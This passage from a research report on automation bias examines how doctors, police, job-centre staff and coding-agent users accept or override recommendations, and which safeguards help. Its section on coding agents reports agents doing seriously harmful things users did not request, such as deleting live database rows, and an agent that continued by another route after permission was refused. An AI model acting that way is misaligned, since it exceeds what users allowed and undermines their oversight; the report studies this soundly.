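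The doctors stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations (about 63 of 76) and 29% of the safe ones. They would have let 71% of the safe recommendations and 17% of the unsafe ones go ahead, a discrimination of 54 points. The share of unsafe recommendations stopped rises to 92% if it includes cases in which the doctors asked for a senior doctor's opinion, which would probably have led to the same result.

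Several features of the experiment made unsafe recommendations easier to catch than usual. The doses were extreme, the doctors had already chosen their own, and they knew that nobody had yet tested the AI on patients in real time. They could also check its recommendations against the patient in front of them. A wrong but plausible diagnosis lacks these warning signs. But doctors disagree about the right doses for sepsis, so some of those who let an unsafe recommendation go ahead may have thought it reasonable.

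Colleagues can also talk a doctor out of a good decision. After each doctor had decided about one of the unsafe recommendations, a researcher playing a nurse argued for the opposite decision. Two of the 38, both junior, gave in and let the recommendation go ahead.

### Police officers and job centers

Public agencies use recommendations on a much larger scale than any experiment. Police in Spain use a system called VioGén to estimate how likely a victim of domestic violence is to be abused again. An officer asks her questions and enters the answers, and the software rates her risk from none to extreme. This prediction works much like a recommendation because her police protection depends on it.

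Police officers can change the risk score VioGén gives, and they are trained to do so when the evidence calls for it. But Spanish officials say that officers accept the score about 95% of the time, according to The New York Times' *An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her* (2024). Eticas, an organization that audits algorithms, gives the same figure in *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén* and argues that the decision is in effect being left to an algorithm. The two figures may not be independent, because Eticas (2024) says it had to study the system from the outside after the government never took up its offer of an internal audit.

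Officers and the software agree partly because the officers' answers help determine the score. An officer who thinks a woman is in danger may record answers that produce a high score, and then have no reason to change it. Neither source reports how often officers would have given the same rating without the software.

Since 2007, current or former partners have killed at least 247 women whose risk had been assessed by VioGén, the software Spain uses to forecast gender violence. The New York Times found that in a judicial review of 98 of these killings, the software had scored 55 of the women as being at negligible or low risk. Better protection may have saved some women scored as high risk, so this doesn't mean that the software misses more than half of the women in serious danger. It also doesn't show that police officers would have rated the 55 women differently by themselves. AlgorithmWatch's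 *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* describes officers with little training in gender-based violence, some of whom rely on the software blindly, but also reports that hardly anyone thinks victims would be better off without it. The Spanish government announced a major overhaul of the system in January 2025, according to The New York Times' *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025).

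Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centers used a 24-question assessment to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could get. *Changing social citizenship through information technology* explains that staff could in theory change someone's profile, but the software recorded the change and staff were supposed to type in a justification. The Berlin research institute HIIG reports that about a third of unemployed people were put in the third profile, which excluded them from most programs. Since the rules made it difficult to change a profile afterwards, people had a strong reason to game the assessment itself, and they tried to.

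Having to give a reason isn't enough to make people comply, though, as Kentucky's bail judges showed.

### Drug-safety alerts

Doctors override some automated warnings nearly every time they see them. When a doctor prescribes two drugs that may be dangerous together, hospital software interrupts with an alert. In effect, the alert recommends that she change the prescription, but she can usually override it and carry on. High override rates are a familiar problem, as Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020) note in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*. Three studies give a sense of the range:

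| Setting | Alerts | Overridden |
|---|---|---|
| Teaching hospital, "very severe" interactions only, 2019–2021 | 38,409 | 88% |
| Inpatients at a Saudi hospital, 2020 | 7,098 | 92% |
| Primary care practices linked to Harvard hospitals, 2009–2011 | 24,849 | 60% |

These doctors don't seem to show automation bias, but many of the alerts deserved to be overridden. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system*, which studied the teaching hospital, found that a single combination of two types of blood thinner caused half of the alerts. The software looked for overlapping prescriptions over too long a period and didn't use relevant facts about the patient, such as heart readings. When pharmacists reviewed overrides, they recommended a change in only 3.2% of cases.

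The primary care practices had already screened out many unimportant alerts, and doctors there accepted a far larger share of the rest, but they may still have made serious mistakes more often. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined 496 overrides by the doctors who overrode alerts most often and classified 32% as inappropriate. If those overrides were typical, doctors wrongly dismissed about 19 of every 100 alerts. The same calculation for the teaching hospital gives about 3 in 100, despite its higher override rate. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different standards and the primary care sample probably exaggerates the problem, but it shows that an override rate alone is a poor measure of safety.

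A doctor who overrides a warning may still have taken it into account. Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari (2023) report in *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* that the most common reasons doctors at the Saudi hospital gave for overrides were that they would monitor the patient as recommended (33%) or adjust the dose as recommended (27%). So in about 60% of overrides, the doctor kept the prescription but said they would take the recommended precaution. These reasons don't show whether the doctors then did so.

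### Why officers accept and doctors override

Spanish officers accept about 95% of risk scores, while doctors at two hospitals overrode about 90% of drug alerts. Following a risk score and following a drug alert require different actions, so these rates don't show that police trust computers more than doctors do.

One difference is which choice takes less effort. An officer who accepts a score can move on to the next task, but one who changes it has to justify a different score. A doctor who accepts an alert has to rethink her prescription, but she can override it and carry on. In both jobs, people usually choose the option that lets them get on with their work. The research on ordinary defaults found little sign that effort mattered, but most of those studies asked people to make a single choice. A small effort may matter much more when someone has to make it fifty times a day.

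Workload also affects how closely people check recommendations. A doctor who gets an alert with almost every prescription can't investigate them all, so she may dismiss the few that matter along with the rest. By contrast, the Allegheny County hotline staff, who could check each family's records, turned down about a third of the investigations their tool labeled "mandatory".

The false-alarm rate matters because doctors see what happens after they override a drug alert. A doctor who has overridden the same warning many times without harming a patient has good reason to expect the next one to be useless too. An officer who accepts a low risk score gets less feedback. If the woman stays safe, the score seems to have been right, and most women with low scores report no further abuse. Officials put the share who report being harmed again at 14% for women at low risk and 8% for those at negligible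 risk. An officer could therefore accept many low scores before learning of a serious mistake.

These explanations fit the figures, but nobody has tested them by varying one feature at a time across the two systems. Officers and doctors also differ in training, status and how much trouble they face if they are wrong.

### Approving a coding agent's actions

Coding agents offer a way to test whether people tend to choose whatever keeps the work moving. By default, many of these agents pause for the user's approval before running a command or changing a file. The prompts are frequent, most of the commands are harmless, and approving them lets the work continue, so people with this tendency should approve nearly everything.

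They do. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approve 97% of permission prompts. An earlier article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reported 93%. But users approve only 61% of the agent's plans for whole tasks. Plans appear less often and describe the agent's proposed actions in ordinary language, so users can form an opinion about them more easily. Users may also reject a plan just to ask for changes.

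Approving 97% of prompts would be sensible if 97% of the commands were safe. To find out whether people were reading the prompts, Anthropic had a research company hire 1,053 professional testers for what appeared to be an ordinary coding study. In each session, the text of one prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command.

| What people saw | Share approved |
|---|---|
| Ordinary prompts, real users | 97% |
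| Dangerous command, all testers | 86% |
| Dangerous command, early in a session | About 83% |
| Dangerous command, after 50 or more prompts | About 95% |

The discrimination is only about 11 points, although the comparison mixes real users with paid testers. Few programmers would have typed such a command themselves, so the error rate without AI is probably close to zero. Nearly all of these approvals would then count as harm that the prompt failed to prevent. The rise over a session looks like fatigue, though testers who got through 50 prompts may also have been faster and less careful from the start.

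The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. But they knew someone was evaluating them, which might have made them more careful. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it published the figures to explain why it was replacing most prompts with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands.

Some of these approvals lead to damage. Anthropic looked at real sessions that its safety system had flagged, which are far from typical. In 6.3% of those with manual approval, the agent had done something seriously harmful that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database. The figure was 2.4% for flagged sessions with the automated check. Users could choose between the two modes, so different kinds of work may explain some of the gap.

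In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Developers who knew of security or privacy problems approved actions this way more often than those who didn't, perhaps because heavy users both hear about more problems and have more approval prompts to get through.

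People approve finished code much less readily. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who reviewed AI-written changes to open-source software. They approved the changes in only 30% of their earlier reviews and 37% of their later ones. Most of the other reviews were comments, not rejections. As reviewers gained experience, they also wrote 22% fewer comments on specific lines of code. Approval of human-written changes to the same projects fell over roughly the same period, so the reviewers were not just becoming more lenient in general. They may have been paying less attention, or the AI agents may have been writing better code. The study did not measure code quality, so it could not separate these explanations.

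Many users avoid deciding whether to approve an agent's actions. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission prompts switched off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), which analyzed 290 reports of problems with agents and users' files, found that 80 involved actions the user had set the agent to approve automatically. Another 31 involved prompts that didn't make the consequences clear. One prompt asked to run a short, routine-looking setup command, and even a careful reader could approve it without realizing that this allowed any code hidden in the setup file to run.

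*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) points out that coding agents can look for another way to finish a task after a user refuses permission. One user refused several requests, watched the agent continue by a different route, and could not tell whether it was still respecting the limit they had tried to set.

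## Do training, incentives and required human review stop bad recommendations?

Laws and company policies often guard against bad recommendations by requiring a person to approve each decision. The idea is that a trained reviewer who has to answer for mistakes will catch most of the machine's errors. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) points out that this depends on people reviewing effectively and consistently, which they don't always do.

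As with wording and layout, the test of each measure is what it does to right recommendations as well as wrong ones.

### Training

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial held in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. In the trial, 44 physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All of them had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the answers critically. They could consult GPT-4o's recommendations along with their usual resources, but didn't have to. Half of the physicians had access to the unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases.

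About 70% of participants in both groups consulted the model, according to NEJM Clinician. Three physicians who didn't know which group an answer came from graded the diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

| Outcome | Unaltered recommendations | Errors in three of six | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points |
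| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points |

(The adjusted differences come from a statistical model, so they don't equal the simple gaps.)

These averages probably understate the effect of each error, because half of the recommendations were still sound. If the two groups did equally well on the three unaltered cases, the gap in first-choice diagnoses on the three altered cases would have been about 29 points.

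However, the comparison group received correct advice rather than none, so some of the gap reflects help that the other physicians didn't get, not harm from the errors. An earlier Pakistani trial, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, gives a rough idea of how such physicians do without AI. Among the 58 who completed it, those with a language model scored 71.4% and those with only conventional resources scored 42.6%. In the later trial, physicians who received flawed advice on half their cases scored 73.3%, so they may still have done better than they would have without AI. But the cases in the two trials may have differed in difficulty, and good advice on three cases could have hidden serious harm on the other three.

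In the earlier trial, the model alone also scored 11.5 points higher than the physicians who used it. The two trials suggest that trained physicians can miss some of the benefit of good advice and still be misled by bad advice.

Neither trial compared trained physicians with untrained ones, so the trials can't show how much the courses helped. Untrained physicians might have done even worse. But *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) cites older evidence that training reduces some aspects of automation bias without eliminating it, even when people are also explicitly told to verify the system's output.

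### Warnings and confidence signals

Unlike a course, a warning can appear when someone needs it, but a general warning is easy to ignore. In *Think Before You Accept*, the experiment on AI writing suggestions, all the students saw a note that AI-generated content can include mistakes. Nearly a third of those who only had to accept or reject each suggestion still accepted all eight, including four that were deliberately flawed.

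A more specific warning might work better. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a trial registration from Lahore University of Management Sciences, describes a plan to test this with ChatGPT-5.1 but gives no results. Under the plan, physicians with at least ten hours of training diagnose six cases, three of which have errors planted in the recommendations. One group sees only the recommendations. The other also sees ChatGPT's usual accuracy on medical test questions and a colored signal for each recommendation.

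Three AI models rate their confidence in the recommendation, and the software averages the ratings to choose the signal's color. The signal is red if the average is below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it is higher but short of 100%, and green only at 100%. If ChatGPT is usually right 80% of the time, ratings of 90%, 85% and 50% average 75%, so the physician sees red. She would see orange if the average were 90%.

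The accuracy figure in this warning is the same for every case, so it can make physicians more or less willing to follow the AI but can't help them identify which recommendations to doubt. The color varies from case to case, so it could help them distinguish right recommendations from wrong ones if red appears mainly on the wrong ones. But if all three models share the same mistaken belief, the physician could see a green signal next to a dangerous recommendation.

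Planted errors may also make the colors look more useful than they would be in practice. A model may easily detect a mistake a researcher inserted into its answer but assign high confidence to a mistake of its own. The three sound recommendations are just as important, because they can show whether the signals also discourage physicians from following good advice.

### Forcing people to think

Doctors sometimes use checklists, or pause before settling on a diagnosis, to avoid jumping to conclusions. Psychologists call these methods cognitive forcing because they interrupt a quick judgment and make the person think about the decision. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested whether the same idea could reduce overreliance on AI.

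They showed 199 online workers photographs of meals. For each meal, participants had to remove the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and choose a replacement with a similar flavor and fewer carbohydrates. Some worked alone. Others immediately saw suggestions from a simulated AI with an explanation, and in one version a note when the AI was uncertain. The remaining participants had one of three forcing designs:

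- They saw the AI's suggestion only if they clicked a button.
- They made their own choice first, then saw the suggestion and could change their answer.
- They waited 30 seconds while a message said that the AI was processing the image.

Overall, the forcing designs reduced overreliance compared with showing the suggestion and explanation straight away, but participants still followed some wrong suggestions when they would have chosen better alone. They also gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. The benefits were greater on average for participants who enjoy effortful thinking, so these designs may be least effective for the people who most need them.

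Later evidence suggests that some of these designs are weak by themselves. The physicians in Pakistan could also choose whether to consult the AI, and its errors still misled them. In the study by Fogliato and colleagues, answering before they saw the AI's advice made veterinary radiologists less likely to follow it, but hardly changed how well they could tell when it was right.

Forcing can also fail. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment on psychiatric decisions about the risk of violence, with 373 participants, in which three forcing methods failed to reduce the bias that AI recommendations introduced. It also describes five studies, with 731 participants, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem without it. Forcing may likewise help only when the AI's answer is easy to check. A person can look at a plate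 again and notice the rice, but a pause doesn't give a psychiatrist any new evidence about whether a patient will become violent.

The type of thinking reviewers are asked to do seems to matter too. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) gave 214 people writing tasks, such as analyzing a set of product reviews, along with an AI's plan and draft. Before judging the draft, one group answered questions about the plan's hidden assumptions, another considered what would happen if one of its steps changed, and a third did both.

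Questions about assumptions reduced overreliance most, without making the task feel more demanding. Adding what-if questions didn't help and may have made things worse, yet people thought the what-if questions were more helpful. Like the ratings in the meal experiment, this suggests that a company could easily choose the wrong safeguards if it chooses them by asking users what they like.

### Asking for a written reason

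Making people explain their decisions produces the clearest improvement in how well they tell good recommendations from bad ones. In *Think Before You Accept*, students in a university data science course wrote a short research proposal, and GPT-4.1 suggested eight changes to it. Four were sound, and the other four cited a made-up or misapplied theory, recommended irrelevant data, misinterpreted possible results or proposed an unsuitable structure. The researchers randomly assigned some students only to accept or reject each suggestion, and others to also write a brief reason each time.

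| Students | Accepted sound suggestions | Accepted flawed suggestions | Discrimination | Accepted all eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept or reject only | 81% | 65% | 16 points | 31% |
| Accept or reject, with a reason | 86% | 41% | 45 points | 16% |

Students who had to give reasons accepted far fewer flawed suggestions, and there was no sign that they accepted fewer sound ones. Students who decided on each suggestion separately without giving reasons accepted all eight about as often as students who had a single button for accepting the whole batch.

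This result contrasts with the bail decisions in Kentucky and the Polish job centers. Officials there had to give reasons only when they departed from the recommendation, which made following it easier. The students had to explain acceptances as well as rejections. An organization that asks for reasons only when someone disagrees with the AI may therefore encourage people to accept bad recommendations.

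Many of the students' reasons were poor. Those who accepted flawed suggestions often wrote something vague, such as "it's reasonable", or repeated the benefits claimed in the suggestions. Only 14 of the 64 students who had to give reasons rejected the dubious theory because they doubted it was true. Others rejected it because it didn't support their argument, reasoning that could lead them to reject a real theory next time.

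It isn't clear why asking students for reasons worked. Those who had to write them also spent longer on their decisions, and the request may have hinted that something was wrong. But a general hint should have made them more suspicious of the sound suggestions too, and they weren't. The researchers didn't check whether the final proposals were better.

The benefit would be smaller with a more reliable AI. If 5 of every 100 suggestions were flawed and people responded as these students did, asking for reasons would reduce the number of flawed suggestions they accept from about 3.3 to 2.1. Among students who didn't accept everything, those who gave reasons took a median of about five minutes to review eight suggestions, while the others took two. At that rate, reviewing 100 suggestions would take about 37 minutes longer and prevent one or two bad changes. The extra time may not be worthwhile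 for a student essay, but it would be for prescriptions of a dangerous drug.

### Pay, feedback and accountability

Incentives can make people try harder to check recommendations, but they don't reliably prevent harm from bad ones. Pay and feedback led Shaw and Nave's participants to reject more wrong answers but didn't reduce the harm much. In experiments by Jones and colleagues, feedback seemed to increase people's trust in a chatbot that had always been right.

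Holding people responsible for the outcome can encourage them to follow bad recommendations, if they expect more blame for mistakes made by rejecting the AI's advice than for mistakes made by following it. To encourage careful checking, an organization would have to hold people equally responsible for both kinds of mistake.

### What European law asks of human reviewers

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, including many used in hiring, education, credit scoring and law enforcement. The European Commission's *Article 14* says that providers, the companies that supply these systems, must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. These overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system.

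They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias. For some systems that identify people from biometric data, such as faces, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. European or national law can waive this second check for uses such as policing and border control.

Article 14 requires more than having a person sign off on each decision. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) compares it with an older European rule, in the General Data Protection Regulation, that restricts decisions based "solely" on automated processing. A company might try to satisfy the older rule by adding an employee who approves everything, but that employee doesn't provide the effective oversight Article 14 requires. Someone who monitors the system and steps in when necessary might provide better oversight, even without approving every decision.

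In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) believe the Act is the first EU law to name a cognitive bias. They worry that providers will try to meet the duty by just adding a paragraph to the instructions. The physicians in Pakistan had 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically, so a brief notice seems unlikely to help much.

Article 14 requires the provider, which controls the screen and the instructions, to make people aware of automation bias. But people are also more prone to this bias when they are tired or overworked, which their employer controls. Article 26 of the Act requires employers and other organizations that use high-risk systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that these organizations should therefore have to address automation bias as well.

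Enforcing the duty would be difficult because a single bad decision rarely proves that someone trusted the computer too much. The person might have made the same mistake alone. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that experts could examine working conditions and records, including how quickly people approved each decision.

People may also disagree about whether a decision was wrong. Suppose a hiring system selects four of ten men and three of ten women for interviews. Under its provider's standard, women's selection rate should be at least 80% of men's. Here it is 75%, but the person overseeing the system might still reasonably conclude that the selection was fair.

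These duties don't apply yet. According to the National Law Review, an amendment that took effect on July 27, 2026 postponed them from August 2026 to December 2, 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring software. For AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices, Garrigues' *AI digital omnibus regulation has been published* gives the new date as August 2, 2028. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) argues that, in the meantime, whether human review is real will be settled mostly through private contracts, if at all.

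### Can human review make bad tools more acceptable?

Green thinks that policies like these can do more harm than good. Of the 41 policy documents Green reviewed from around the world, 20 restricted fully automated decisions, 14 emphasized human discretion and 7 called for "meaningful" human involvement. In Green's view, the evidence shows that people can't reliably do what any of these policies require. The policies also make matters worse by reassuring the public that a flawed tool is safe and by shifting the blame for its mistakes onto the people who use it.

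In one of Green's examples, Detroit police wrongfully arrested a Black man after a facial recognition system matched him to a suspect, though the match was clearly wrong. The companies behind the system blamed the officers, and the police chief blamed a "horrible investigation". Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green argues that the people who chose to use such a system were more responsible than the officers who trusted it.

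This kind of reassurance does harm when it leads an agency to accept more extra errors than its reviewers catch. Suppose a tool makes 10 bad recommendations in every 100, and human reviewers catch a fifth of them, leaving eight. If the promise of human review persuades the agency to accept a worse tool that makes 13 in every 100, more than ten will get through, and the agency would have done better with the original tool and no reviewers. If reviewers caught 80% of the errors, the agency could use a tool that makes almost five times as many as the original, and fewer than ten would still get through. Green's argument is therefore strongest when human review is weak but people believe it is strong.

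Green's evidence shows that human review often fails, but not that it has to. Green accepts that research could improve it, and mentions cognitive forcing as a promising approach. The experiment with written reasons supports the view that review can work, as does the finding that intensive care doctors stopped most of the unsafe treatment recommendations. The AI Act presents human oversight as a way to reduce the risks that remain after a system has met the Act's other requirements, so it doesn't rely on review alone.

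The word "effectively" in Article 14 could also help address Green's criticism. If regulators took it seriously, they could require evidence that human reviewers catch errors before letting an organization rely on those reviewers. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) discusses empirical tests of this kind. Requiring such evidence would bring the law closer to Green's proposal that government agencies show that a tool is appropriate and that people can oversee it, then get public approval before using it.

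This reply depends on regulators demanding such tests. It also doesn't answer one of Green's objections, that better human review could make it harder to get rid of a tool that is unjust even when it is accurate, as critics say police facial recognition is.

### Which measures work best?

The ranking below gives most weight to evidence that a measure helps people reject wrong recommendations without losing right ones.

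| Measure | Effect on following wrong recommendations | Effect on following right ones | Main weakness of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Written reasons for every decision | Fell from 65% to 41% | No sign of a loss | One experiment, in one university course |
| 2. Cognitive forcing | Usually falls | Can also fall, especially when people answer first | Results vary, and it failed in psychiatric decisions |
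| 3. Pay and feedback | Fell in some experiments | Little sign of a loss | May not help when errors are rare or hard to see |
| 4. Training | Trained physicians still made serious mistakes | Unknown | No comparison with untrained physicians |
| 5. Required approval alone | Often remains high | Depends on how easy it is to refuse | Few direct comparisons with no review |

Cognitive forcing has been studied more than written reasons, but it is less clear that it helps people tell good recommendations from bad ones. Some versions may just make people follow the AI less.

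Required approval comes last because it lets people stop a bad recommendation but doesn't help them recognize one. Testers who could block a coding agent's dangerous commands approved most of them.

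## Estimating when a bad recommendation becomes a harmful action

None of these safeguards catches every bad recommendation. How much damage the rest do depends on how many there are, how many people they sway, whether those people act, and whether anyone stops them in time. Multiplying these together gives a rough estimate:

extra harmful actions = decisions × share with a bad recommendation × (following rate when it is bad − unaided error rate) × chance the person carries out the choice × chance nobody catches it in time

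Suppose, using made-up numbers, that a system gives recommendations for 10,000 decisions and 5% of them are bad. People follow 80% of the bad ones, but in 30% of those cases they would have made the same choice without the system. They carry out half of these choices, and someone catches 60% of those in time.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bad recommendations | 10,000 × 0.05 | 500 |
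| Extra bad choices | 500 × (0.80 − 0.30) | 250 |
| Extra bad choices that people carry out | 250 × 0.5 | 125 |
| Extra harmful actions | 125 × 0.4 | 50 |

Someone who simply counted the harmful actions that followed bad advice would find 80. The other 30 would have happened anyway.

Because the terms multiply, halving any one of them halves the extra harm. Making half as many bad recommendations would have this effect. So would lowering the following rate from 80% to 55%, which would cut the gap between that rate and the unaided error rate from 50 points to 25.

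The formula also assumes that its terms are unrelated, but they often aren't. If a system makes most of its mistakes on hard cases, people would have got many of those cases wrong without it, so using their average unaided error rate overstates the harm the system causes. A colleague who is supposed to catch mistakes may be less likely to do so if she sees the same recommendation. The formula also ignores severity, so a harmful action that wastes an afternoon counts as much as one that kills someone.

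We can check the subtraction in the middle against Shaw and Nave's first experiment. People who consulted the chatbot followed its wrong answers about 80% of the time, and people without it got 54% of the problems wrong, a gap of 26 points. Test scores give a second estimate. Having a wrong answer available lowered accuracy by 14.3 points, but people consulted the chatbot on only 53% of those problems. If it affected only those who consulted it, their accuracy fell by about 27 points (14.3 divided by 0.53). The two estimates are close, but both assume that the people who consulted the chatbot would otherwise have done about as well as everyone else.

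### How often can a system be wrong and still help?

The formula leaves out the mistakes that good recommendations prevent. Suppose a right recommendation raises people's accuracy by some number of points (the gain) and a wrong one lowers it by some number (the loss). If the system is wrong in a share e of cases, the average change in accuracy is:

(1 − e) × gain − e × loss

The average effect on scores is zero when the error rate, e, equals gain / (gain + loss). In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, the gain was about 25 points and the loss about 15, so the break-even error rate was 25 / 40, or 62.5% (64% with unrounded figures). The chatbot could therefore have been wrong on six of every ten problems without lowering people's average score.

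The rate is so high partly because the problems were hard. People working alone got more than half of them wrong, so the chatbot had more mistakes to correct than right answers to spoil. The fund-choice experiment by Greubel and colleagues shows how much this matters. Some of their participants needed a fund that was hard to identify as the better one, while others needed one that most people picked without help:

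| Better fund | Right without advice | Right with good advice | Right with bad advice | Break-even error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard to identify | 28.1% | 74.4% | 15.8% | 79% |
| Easy to identify | 87.7% | 95.0% | 48.4% | 16% |

The chatbot influenced both groups about equally. Its bad advice led people to get wrong 44% of the choices they would otherwise have got right in the first group, and 45% in the second. Its good advice corrected about 60% of the mistakes in each group. The break-even rates differ because the second group would have got more choices right without the chatbot. A system has to be more accurate to help people who are already good at a task. If the same proportions held for an expert who makes mistakes only 5% of the time, the break-even rate would be about 7%.

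Break-even is a poor safety standard, though, because it treats an extra good decision and an extra bad one as equally important. Suppose a chatbot tells 1,000 people with headaches whether they need to see a doctor urgently, and its answers affect their decisions as much as in Shaw and Nave's experiment. At an error rate of 62.5%, its right answers would lead to 94 more good decisions and its wrong answers to 94 more bad ones. If each good decision saved someone an unnecessary appointment and each bad one left a stroke untreated, the harm would far outweigh the benefit.

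To allow for this, the loss can be multiplied by how much worse a wrong decision is than a right one is good:

| An extra wrong decision costs | Break-even error rate |
|---|---|
| As much as an extra right one saves | 62.5% |
| 10 times as much | 14% |
| 100 times as much | 1.6% |
| 1,000 times as much | 0.17% |

Even the adjusted rate only shows when using a system is better than using none. A hospital choosing between two systems should also ask which does less harm.

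### Three cases

The ranges below combine the evidence from earlier sections with some guesses. To make the cases comparable, each has 10,000 decisions and 500 bad recommendations. This 5% error rate is a guess, and real systems could do much better or worse.

| | Expert with independent evidence | Person seeking private advice without feedback | Official with a heavy caseload |
|---|---|---|---|
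| Following rate minus unaided error rate | 0.05–0.32 | 0.25–0.55 | 0.05–0.57 |
| Chance of carrying out the choice | 0.9–1 (guess) | 0.2–0.75 (lower end is a guess) | 0.9–1 (guess) |
| Chance nobody catches it in time | 0.2–0.8 (mostly a guess) | 0.5–0.95 (guess) | 0.5–0.95 (guess) |
| Extra harmful actions | 5–130 | 13–200 | 11–270 |

These ranges overlap too much to rank the three cases. The ends of each range are less likely than the middle, because they require every term to take its best or worst value at once.

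For the expert, the largest uncertainty is how much a bad recommendation influences her decision. The trauma simulation suggests an effect of about 5 points, because clinicians there rarely gave up a right answer after a wrong recommendation. But seeing AI prompts lowered British breast-screening readers' accuracy by 32 points on the cancers that the AI missed. For the Spanish family doctors, the effect was 17 points.

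Independent evidence therefore protects an expert only if she looks at it and can tell from it that the AI is wrong. The intensive care doctors could do this easily because the unsafe doses were extreme.

Once a doctor signs an order, other people usually carry it out. The only evidence on whether someone would catch a mistake also comes from the intensive care simulation, where some participants asked for a senior doctor's opinion. If those senior doctors had always been right, they would have caught about half of the unsafe recommendations that the participants would otherwise have let through. Most hospitals don't have a senior doctor on hand for every decision, so the range in the table is wide.

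The influence of bad advice is better established for people seeking private advice. Shaw and Nave's results give the low end of the range, and the film questions give the high end. The students who received no feedback from Jones and colleagues fall in between. A chatbot that had always been wrong raised their rate of switching about 49 percentage points above chance when they were very unsure of their answers, and about 45 points when they were confident and right. Confidence made people less likely to switch but made little difference to the advice's influence.

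The most important factor in this case is whether the person acts on the advice. In the trial by Luettgau and colleagues, about three-quarters of participants said they had followed the chatbot's advice, but nobody verified this, and some would have done the same thing anyway. A friend or a pharmacist might talk the person out of a bad idea, but it isn't their job to review the person's decisions.

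The assumption that 5% of recommendations are bad may be too pessimistic for this case. In the same trial, only 22 of the 2,302 participants would have seen a potentially harmful message if the researchers had not filtered the conversations. At that rate, 10,000 conversations would include about 96 bad recommendations and lead to between 2 and 37 extra harmful actions. But advice can be bad without looking harmful to a reviewer. Even a low rate could also lead to many harmful actions, because hundreds of millions of people use chatbots.

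The effect of bad advice could also be smaller than the table suggests when people care about the decision. *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026), an experiment on pension portfolios with 400 participants, compared how far people's choices were from an AI's recommendation before and after they received it. A participant who started ten points further from the recommendation than another typically ended up more than nine points further away. This looks much closer to the stubbornness in judge-advisor studies than to the results of the film experiments. If people treat most important personal decisions this way, the low end of the range should be close to zero.

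For a busy official, the biggest gap in the evidence is how often the official would make the same mistake without the software. Spanish police accept about 95% of VioGén's risk scores, but nobody has published how often they would make the same errors unaided. If officers would have made the same mistake as the software 90% of the time, a wrong score raises the chance of that mistake by only 5 percentage points, compared with 65 points if they would have made it 30% of the time.

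The range in the table comes from other officials. Kentucky's recommendation changed bail decisions near the high-risk cut-off by about 5 percentage points, although those recommendations weren't necessarily bad. In Allegheny County, staff investigated 57% of the families that the tool had mistakenly marked as mandatory to investigate, so the mistaken flags could have raised the investigation rate by at most 57 points. Even 57 points may be too low for someone who is very tired. After 50 or more prompts, testers approved about 95% of a coding agent's dangerous commands.

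The closest thing to an experiment on workload is Shaw and Nave's second one, in which some participants had 30 seconds per problem. The table shows their scores when they worked alone, and the scores of those who used the chatbot at least twice when it was wrong:

| | Correct without the chatbot | Correct when the chatbot was wrong (regular users) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No time limit | 46.9% | 20.4% | 26.5 points |
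| 30 seconds | 32.6% | 12.1% | 20.5 points |

Among people shown a wrong answer, those in a hurry did worst, but the wrong answer affected them less because they would have got more of the problems wrong anyway. Regular users may also have been worse at the problems than other participants, which would exaggerate both differences. An overworked office could therefore look relatively safe by the formula while making bad decisions. Reducing its caseload might help more than improving the software.

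Officials also make many decisions. Someone who handles 50 cases a day reaches 10,000 in 200 working days.

### Recommendations that are bad on purpose

So far, the share of bad recommendations has measured how often a system fails. But a company that profits from bad advice could choose that share. It could set it at 100%, or give bad advice only to the customers most likely to follow it.

Greubel and colleagues ran an online experiment in April and May 2026. Participants received 100 units of experimental money in each of six periods and decided how much of it to invest. They then chose between two funds that tracked the same made-up index and differed only in their fees. One charged 2 units per purchase and 9% of the final value, while the other charged 6 units and 3%.

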